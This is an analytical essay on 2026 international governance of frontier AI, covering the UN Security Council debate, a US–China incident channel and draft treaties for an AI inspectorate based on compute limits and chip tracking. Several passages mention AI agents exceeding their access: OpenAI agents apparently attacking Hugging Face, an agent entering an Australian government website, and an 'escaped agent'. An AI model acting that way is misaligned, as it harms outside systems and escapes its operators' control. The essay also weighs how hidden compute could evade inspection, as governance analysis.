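California is the strongest example of a voluntary practice becoming law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety frameworks when the state made publication compulsory, and Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what leading companies were doing. The law did not turn the institutes' existing access to unreleased models into a legal right, and neither the US federal government nor the British government had done so by the autumn of 2026.

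Illinois may become the first case where access went from voluntary to legally required, since outside evaluators were already working with leading companies before the state required audits. But we would also expect this sequence if lawmakers were simply alarmed by AI and borrowed the familiar tool of auditing from finance.

Voluntary access can also make legislation less likely, because a government that does not want to regulate can cite an accord that includes auditors as evidence that the problem is being handled. Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI, so the White House Accord may be meant more as a substitute for a federal law than as preparation for one. Neither that accord nor the Paris declaration sets a date for making its promises binding.

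The binding laws come from the EU, individual countries and American states, and they apply to foreign companies mainly because those companies sell there. This gives the European Commission some influence over both American and Chinese developers, which no other inspecting authority has. It also exposes the Commission to pressure from Washington, where Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic would test whether European governments are willing to keep enforcing these laws under that pressure.

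A company that finds the demands too heavy can stop selling in Europe. It can also keep its most capable model for its own researchers and never put it on any market. M in the calculation above is then zero for that model, and the Commission may have no right to see it.

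## The 2026 debate over an international AI body

An international body could in principle inspect a model that its developer never sells abroad, if the developer's government had agreed to let inspectors in. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission proposed exploring such a body. On 23 September, the UN Security Council discussed the safety of advanced AI, and the United States rejected any form of global control. On 25 September, the United States and China announced that they would hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

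### The Finnish–Norwegian proposal

Finland and Norway led the proposal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
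3. UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request is cautiously worded. Governments would only explore the idea, and "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing a method. The Call gives the institution no right to enter a building or examine a model, and proposes no penalty for a company or country that refuses. It also addresses the request for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory.

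The Call does not specify the capability thresholds or who would decide that a model had crossed one. If only the developer tests the model, the developer effectively decides when governments meet. A threshold based on the computation used in training, as in the EU's AI Act, is easier to check but is a poorer measure of what a model can do. Convening states is a weaker step than an IAEA referral, but governments could meet about a dangerous model before it had harmed anyone, whereas the IAEA's Board reports a state after finding a breach or a failure of verification.

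This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. The IAEA's Statute also gave inspectors no access until individual states signed agreements, so a founding text that lacks detail doesn't rule out inspections later. But the Statute at least described the inspectors' rights, which the Call leaves for later.

The list published on 21 September has 22 names, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. It includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. It does not include anyone from the United States, China or the other three permanent members of the Security Council. France's absence is easy to overlook, because France convened the Council's meeting on AI that week and five of the Call's countries signed its Paris declaration in November. The Commission president's signature does not commit France either. (A former OECD official writing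 in IPS Journal in October credits the proposal to Finland, Norway and "more than 20 other countries". The Call stayed open for endorsement, so others may have joined.)

Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia all signed and held elected seats on the Council in 2026. That gave the proposal some support there, but far from enough to pass a resolution.

The IPS Journal writer wants the institution to have mandatory risk registries, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. Her model is the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under assessment cannot block the report on itself. This would be a big improvement on the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself, but the rule only covers what the institution may publish. The writer points out that few countries have an AI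 ministry and that the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies, so it is unclear which officials would represent each country.

### What the Security Council heard

The meeting on 23 September was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

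Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the most demanding proposals. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). Licensing would let a regulator stop a dangerous model before release if the regulator could examine it. Bengio also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

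Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted rapid incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, followed by systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify what others were doing (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

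All three asked for incident reporting, which is probably the easiest part to agree on. Altman and Amodei have a commercial interest in common standards because these would also bind their competitors, but they were asking for more international oversight than their own government was willing to accept.

The five permanent members disagreed about how much of this should be international. The table draws on Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) and dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

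| Permanent member | Position on 23 September |
|---|---|
| China | Wants stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation; opposes technological monopolies |
| France | Wants countries to write rules together within the UN and build a global governance mechanism |
| Russia | Wants each state to decide its own controls, with talks among governments based on consensus |
| United Kingdom | Says governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and cannot leave public protection to the companies |
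| United States | Rejects global governance; wants countries to share best practices and build their own expertise |

Only France among the five clearly asked for binding work at the UN. On the central question of who should control AI, Russia was closer to the United States than to China.

The United States had already taken this position in February, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (New India Abroad, *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). At the Council he warned that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". He argued mainly that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, so countries should first develop expertise at home.

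That is a reasonable objection to writing detailed rules in New York, but a weaker one to inspection, because officials learn about a technology partly by examining it. The IPS Journal article draws the opposite conclusion from Kratsios's remark and argues that the new institution should have its own experts and budget. American officials do accept some cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on certain security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)).

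China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded much more favourable to international governance. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and said technology companies should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopolies to pursue "digital hegemony", so he was asking for wider access to technology as well as for safety. China risks little by supporting cooperation in general while the United States is blocking a global body. Letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese developer's offices would be stronger evidence of its support, but its preference for voluntary transparency in arms control gives reason to doubt that it would agree.

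### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, though the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

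InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House had not said when the planned US-China AI incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. He told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). They would probably need technical staff for this.

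The domestic step matters because a government can't warn anyone about something it hasn't heard of. OpenAI took more than a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, its engineers could have spent that time suspecting an American attack before Washington could explain what had happened. California's normal 15-day reporting deadline would also be too long for this purpose.

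Even with quick reports from companies, a government might prefer to keep an incident quiet. Suppose that reporting costs it E in embarrassment and lost secrets. If it says nothing, there is a chance h that the other government traces the incident and mistakes it for a deliberate attack, at a cost of W. Assuming that a prompt report prevents the misunderstanding, reporting is the better choice when

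h × W > E

If W is 100 and E is 20, h must exceed 0.2. It probably would if an agent disrupted a foreign power grid, because the other country would investigate. If engineers in California catch an escaped agent before it reaches anything abroad, h is close to zero and Beijing would never hear about it. The channel could help prevent a war over an accident, but it would reveal few of the near misses that an inspectorate would most want to study.

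On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He expected the dialogue to include best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Exchanging test methods would help prepare for verification, though neither country has to let the other run the tests.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese account calls for the two countries to keep AI under human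 control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. The report adds that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

The new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is harder to check. A commander counts as "involved" whether they approve a whole operation or each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would have to see military software and records of past decisions, which both armies would be very reluctant to show.

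Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would develop "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This is a change of tone, since he had argued that regulation would help China win, but he still opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects to other countries having a say over American companies rather than to all limits.

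### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council can declare a threat to the peace, even a non-military one, and bind every UN member to respond. In Resolution 2177 (2014) it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security. It could probably say the same of an AI system that attacked hospitals in several countries. But the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are, can veto enforcement against themselves.

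The Security Council could still set minimum duties for all states. Resolution 1540 (2004), adopted under Chapter VII, requires every state to have and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. A committee reviews governments' reports but has no inspectors. A similar resolution on AI could require governments to make their developers report serious incidents quickly. The United States and China might accept this because each would write its own law, and both need such reports for their bilateral channel anyway. The American position on global governance makes even this kind of resolution unlikely for now.

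The Council could also order inspections in another country, as it did in Iraq. It would most plausibly do so if a developer avoided regulation by moving its computers to a small state where neither the United States nor China has a company to protect. But Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he stops them, even fewer frontier models will run in places where the Council could compel an inspection.

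Speed is another difficulty. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes UN procedures designed "in an era of telegrams" as ill-suited to threats that develop much faster. More than thirteen years passed between North Korea's first referral and the first sanctions, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over within a week. The Council would therefore be more useful for creating duties in advance than for stopping an incident in progress.

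The Security Council can at least keep discussing the subject, since no member can veto a meeting, as the October session on Iran showed. Members can use a public meeting to press a government to explain why it has refused inspectors access, though the meeting can't secure that access.

### Two countries or all of them

The argument for starting with Washington and Beijing is mostly practical. They have the leading developers, and each has information the other wants. They can also agree without waiting for nearly 200 governments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support now. He still sees the dialogue as a way to understand the risks and build confidence, VOA reports.

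The US–Soviet inspections are the best precedent for this approach, since they worked for decades without the Security Council. But they began only after the two sides had agreed on exactly what each could see, and the AI dialogue has no such terms yet. Those terms may be hard to negotiate while the United States believes it is ahead and China believes it can catch up.

Bengio and the Call's signatories want an arrangement that includes more countries than the United States and China. "Decisions that affect us all should be made by us all," Bengio told the Council. Australia, which signed the Call, provided a good example the same day, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Australia would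 not have received a warning through a channel between the United States and China. A universal body could also keep working when relations between those two powers deteriorated, just as the IAEA could keep inspecting in Brazil and Argentina if one of them excluded the other's inspectors.

A universal body that the United States refused to join would have no right to visit most of the leading American developers. The UN already has a forum for general discussion, the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Another forum would add little unless it could obtain information that companies did not volunteer.

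The Call's signatories could start without either power. The IPS Journal writer cites the Financial Action Task Force, which governments created in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty or army, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. An AI body could similarly publish which developers had allowed independent evaluation, and its members could refuse to buy from those that had not. This would extend the market pressure the EU already has. The approach would work much better with American participation, since the United States was one of the Task Force's founders and banks everywhere need access to the American financial system.

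A bilateral arrangement could also grow into a universal one. American and Soviet cooperation helped produce the NPT, though that treaty exempted its two main sponsors from inspection. Other governments risk a similar outcome for AI if they let the United States and China write the first draft alone. They therefore have good reason to ask to join the dialogue, or at least to receive its incident reports, before its terms are settled.

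## Draft treaties for an AI inspectorate and how they would be enforced

The Finnish–Norwegian proposal of September 2026 left open what an AI body's inspectors could demand and who would act if a country refused them. Several researchers had already proposed answers, some as complete treaty texts. No government has adopted them, but they are specific enough to test.

### The treaty that came with a book

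In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The book's website hosts *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban developing superintelligence. The drafters admit they do not know international law well and offer their numbers as guesses.

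Their treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs, modelled on those of the OPCW:

- a Conference of all members, which sets policy and adopts the budget
- an Executive Council of 15 members, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by region
- a Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors and proposes technical rules.

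The permanent members would have seats but no veto. The Council would decide most matters by simple majority. Its quorum would be two-thirds, or ten members, so the ten elected members could still meet if all five permanent members walked out, but not if one elected member joined the walkout.

The inspectors' powers depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Up to 10²² operations, the developer needs no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must report the run beforehand, hand over its code and let the Agency's staff see its data under supervision. The Agency may also ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause. The treaty prohibits runs above 10²⁴, a limit a hundred times lower than the threshold in California's law, so it would stop the leading companies from training new frontier models.

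The treaty would also require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (the Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement), which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. At declared facilities, the Agency could station inspectors, install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work on its own machines to see if the results match. If it could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule is much stronger than the IAEA's, whose Board can only report a state when inspectors cannot verify.

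The limit of 16 comes from a simple calculation:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and the drafters assume that a developer achieves half of that. At that rate, sixteen undeclared chips would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

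Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If a majority of the Council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention can allow about five days. Officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site, but this would not catch a model sent out over a cable. The host would also have to approve the inspection team, so it could delay the inspection unless it had already agreed to a list of inspectors.

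A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence could take them alone as a last resort, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

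A country outside the treaty has made no such promise. The drafters rely on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would reject extending it to a training run. The drafters also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, although that bombing ended the inspections there. They note that concentrating chips in a few declared places makes them easier to strike, as Israel and the United States struck Natanz and Fordow. This may help deter cheating, but it gives governments the same reason to withhold a register of their chips as Iran now has for withholding its uranium report.

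### A version for Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, revised this design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They kept the limits on training and chips but reduced the Executive Council to two initial members, the United States and China, which must both agree before the council acts.

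They think this reflects where power over AI lies. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Both governments would also have to agree to any challenge inspection, so either could block one at its own data centre without breaking the agreement. Routine checks would be stricter. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve any training run between the two limits. Each government would also receive everything the joint technical body collects and check it against its own intelligence. This arrangement resembles New START, but with a shared secretariat.

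The two-member Council would also protect a government that misused force. Because the Council reviews Protective Actions, the United States could block a finding that its own attack was disproportionate. In the book's version, the United States would have one of fifteen votes.

Scher and his co-authors accept that the political will for this does not exist yet and suggest working up to it in stages. In MIRI's description, the two governments would first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later test inspection methods together and negotiate binding limits. The incident channel the governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither has promised to disclose its training runs.

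### Designs that ask for less

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals since 2023. They found that the amount of training computation that would bring a model under international rules ranged from 10²¹ operations in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) to 10²⁵ in a proposal by PauseAI, a campaign group.

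Scholefield and colleagues recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development above a threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The American and British institutes currently depend on companies' consent, so their governments would first have to pass laws giving the institutes this power.

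They would also have to decide whether institutes must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe. Institutes would probably order few pauses if they had to prove danger, but they might have to stop nearly everything if developers had to prove safety, because Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

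Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases. The agency would evaluate frontier models, connect the national institutes, develop safeguards through AI summits and monitor compliance. It would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last phase. A separate chip agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their domestic regulation.

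This order is politically sensible because the early steps require little trust. But governments may get used to an agency that does not inspect, as they did while the IAEA left special inspections unused. Belfield's chip agreement partly addresses this risk by introducing random chip audits in its second phase.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose an inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. They developed the idea at a two-day research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. The inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and any data that companies volunteered. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection, without any government having to accuse another.

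Having unusual patterns trigger inspections is a good response to the OPCW's experience, since no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. But someone has to decide how unusual a pattern must be to trigger one. A sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many compliant data centres, while an insensitive one would miss violations. Inspectors would also need the host to let them in.

| Design | Mandate | Access | Who decides on a breach | Penalty |
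|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and on related research | Continuous at declared sites; within 24 hours at suspected sites | Majority of a 15-member council | Surrender of chips, sanctions, sabotage or attack |
| Scher and colleagues | Same limits | Similar, but suspected sites only if the US and China agree | The US and China together | Same |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Oversight of models above a threshold | Audits of models, security and company governance | Network of AI safety institutes | Order to pause development |
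| Belfield | Common standards for regulating frontier AI | Model evaluations first, data-centre inspections last | The agency, when it certifies a country | No imports of advanced chips |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Monitoring of a future AI treaty | Remote data, followed by visits | Not specified | Not specified |

### An undeclared data centre

Satellite images and electricity data might suggest that one of the five permanent members is hiding a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The book's drafters think intelligence services can probably find centres of about this size. At the speed they assume, the centre could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours.

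The first hypothetical case is a treaty with IAEA-style enforcement under which the suspected state has accepted full inspections. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council has accepted full inspections in the nuclear field.

1. The agency asks about the building, and the state replies that it is military.
2. The director general requests a special inspection. The state refuses, and the agency's board declares access essential and urgent.
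3. The state refuses again. The board finds it in non-compliance by majority vote and refers it to the Security Council.
4. The Council meets, and the state vetoes any penalty.

A Security Council veto would end the process, though the board's finding would still be useful to governments that wanted to impose their own sanctions. In North Korea's case, 51 days passed between the formal request for an inspection and the referral to the Council. In that time, this data centre could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice Belfield's figure for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

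The book's treaty is much faster. The accused state has only one of the Council's fifteen votes, so it can't stop the Council from ordering a challenge inspection. If the Council votes within a day and the state takes the full 24 hours to open the site, inspectors could enter two days after the request. The run might be over by then, but the inspectors would find the chips.

If the state refuses to approve the inspectors or let them in, the Council can declare a violation and call for sanctions. An appeal to the UN Security Council would face the same veto as before. The treaty then allows any member to attack the data centre, which goes one step beyond the IAEA's process. But the process would almost certainly stop here too, because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and an attack on one of them could cause a catastrophe of its own. Sabotage would be less dangerous, and the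 drafters point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. However, Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme without stopping it.

Under Scher and colleagues' two-member Council, the United States and China could together order an inspection in Britain, France or Russia, none of which would have a vote. But either could stop the process at the first request if the data centre were in its own country. The Council would then make no finding, so this design would do less than the IAEA's against the two countries with most of the leading developers. The other government would have to rely on its own intelligence and decide whether to act alone.

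### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Inspectors could use many of the IAEA's tools in a data centre, including registers, seals, cameras and records of who has handled each chip. Nuclear inspectors already deal with private ownership. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The book's proposal would leave large data centres in private hands and compensate owners if a government had to take their chips.

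Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material a bomb needs, but nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and that number falls as methods improve. The 2025 draft cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability drop by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three years to give the same protection.

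A single discovery can also reduce the number of operations needed faster than the average rate. The same draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold. Both treaty drafts would therefore restrict research on better training methods and chips. Inspectors might interview researchers and keep track of where they work, which is probably the most intrusive part of either text. The drafts describe this as feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Both drafts also let the head of the inspectorate immediately tighten the numerical limits for 30 days.

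Chips are easy to count, but the same chip can run an old chatbot or train a new model. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day at the speed the drafters assume. If inspectors can account for its work to within 1%, the owner could hide up to 8.6 × 10²² operations a day, enough to complete a prohibited training run in about 12 days. South Africa's uranium accounts presented the same difficulty. The drafters would limit the speed of connections between chips, so that customers could still use existing models but nobody could easily train a large new one.

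Secrets are harder to protect in an AI inspection than in a nuclear one, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, while a visitor to an enrichment plant might only learn something about centrifuges. The book's treaty allows supervised access to training data, with a log and protection against copying. A system like the Trilateral Initiative's red and green lights could also help, if engineers can reduce the inspectors' questions to a few with yes-or-no answers.

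Pay could make it hard to recruit inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put IAEA and OPCW salaries at $80,000–130,000 a year and those of senior engineers in frontier AI at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Companies or governments could lend their experts, as governments did for UNSCOM, but people would question whom the inspectors were working for.

The best reply to these doubts is that very few companies can make the chips. Belfield reports that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Tracking new chips from these factories should be easier than tracking uranium from mines around the world.

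It would not help inspectors find chips that somebody has already bought. A country could run a secret project on old chips even if they were a small share of the world's total, so the drafters want governments to track them down. China's claim to Taiwan is another complication. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the Agency and the United States, and the drafters suggest doing the same for chips.

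### Who gets to inspect whom

A team at an AI safety hackathon looked at how arms-control treaties distribute the power to verify compliance. One member coded 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database on three points: access (the authority to inspect), burden (the duty to report and comply) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden tended to increase together, while recourse lagged behind. Bilateral agreements had stronger inspections and heavier duties than multilateral ones, which gave members more opportunity to consult.

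The study measured what treaties contain, which may differ from how governments used them. Its codes do not show who bears the duties, so the NPT looks fairly mild despite its exemption for five states. The team had to assess legitimacy and the freedom to leave separately, by judgement. It is also unclear how much the gap in recourse matters in a two-party treaty, because a government that objects to a finding can threaten to close its own sites to inspectors.

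Two teams at the Uppsala event used the Centre's data to study who carries out inspections. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms. Governments inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, while nearly half of the multilateral ones used an institution. Institutions also handled nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenges, though 13 is too few to conclude much from.

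Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee AI laboratories under bilateral agreements for now and prepare for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for a multilateral treaty, partly because institutions have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments inspecting each other have. Both recommendations could be right if the United States and China start with a bilateral agreement and other countries join later.

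The two-member Council closely fits the pattern in the 128 agreements. Every member country would have to register its chips, but only the United States and China could approve a challenge inspection or overrule the technical body. Other members could complain, and the two governments would decide how to respond. The book's treaty is fairer, with ten elected seats and a procedure for complaints about the misuse of force. But it would require the two leading AI powers to let other countries outvote them on their own security, which neither has shown any sign of accepting.

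### Enforcement without the Security Council

Since the Security Council can't punish its permanent members, most of the drafts rely on other penalties, most obviously limits on chip exports. The book's treaty creates a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members, and Belfield would deny the most advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. A few supplier governments could enforce these limits without a UN vote.

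An embargo works slowly, however. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s and a quarter of them wear out each year. After two years of a perfect embargo, it would still have 50,000, down from 75,000 after the first year, and could complete a prohibited run with them in less than six hours. The embargo would stop the country from keeping up with later generations of chips but would do little about a violation already under way.

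A chip embargo would also be hard to use against either leading power. An embargo on the United States would need the help of Taiwan and the Netherlands, which depend on American protection, and of Nvidia, an American company. China already faces American restrictions on advanced chips, so the threat to withhold them is somewhat weaker. An offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections might achieve more, as the offer of fuel oil and reactors did in North Korea, but it would also give China more computing power to misuse if the deal failed.

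Belfield's agency would share the benefits of AI as well as monitor the risks, so it could exclude a violator from research and deny it access to models. Exclusion could matter a good deal to a country without its own AI industry, but it would matter much less to the United States or China.

Reciprocal suspension suits those two countries better, because each wants to see what the other is building. The book mentions an extreme version in which American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's data centres, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's. Another option is chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Punishment could then follow detection almost immediately, which would bring q, the chance of punishment, close to 1.

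But a government could use the switch without proving anything, and an innocent country would lose as much as a guilty one. In a crisis over Taiwan, either side might be tempted to use the switch first. Licensing individual chips is less drastic, but the technology isn't ready. The drafters cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks that could resist tampering by a capable state.

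Coalitions could act against smaller countries. Scher and colleagues believe that a group led by the United States and China could bring in other AI developers or suppress their work. That is plausible, but if those two countries agreed, the Security Council might well be able to act too. A coalition would have much less leverage over the United States or China, apart from access to markets as large as the European Union's.

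Supporters of a ban also think that racing to build superintelligence would leave everyone worse off, including the winner. On that view, G, the gain from cheating in the earlier model, would be negative, and inspectors would mainly have to reassure governments that already wanted to comply. If a government instead thinks it can control the result, G may be so large that no penalty short of war would deter it.

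Governments that agree about the final danger may still think they can safely go one step further than their rivals, and that step could bring very large profits and military advantages. A treaty that only required outside audits and notice of large training runs would require them to give up much less, so the weaker penalties available without the Security Council would be more likely to secure compliance.
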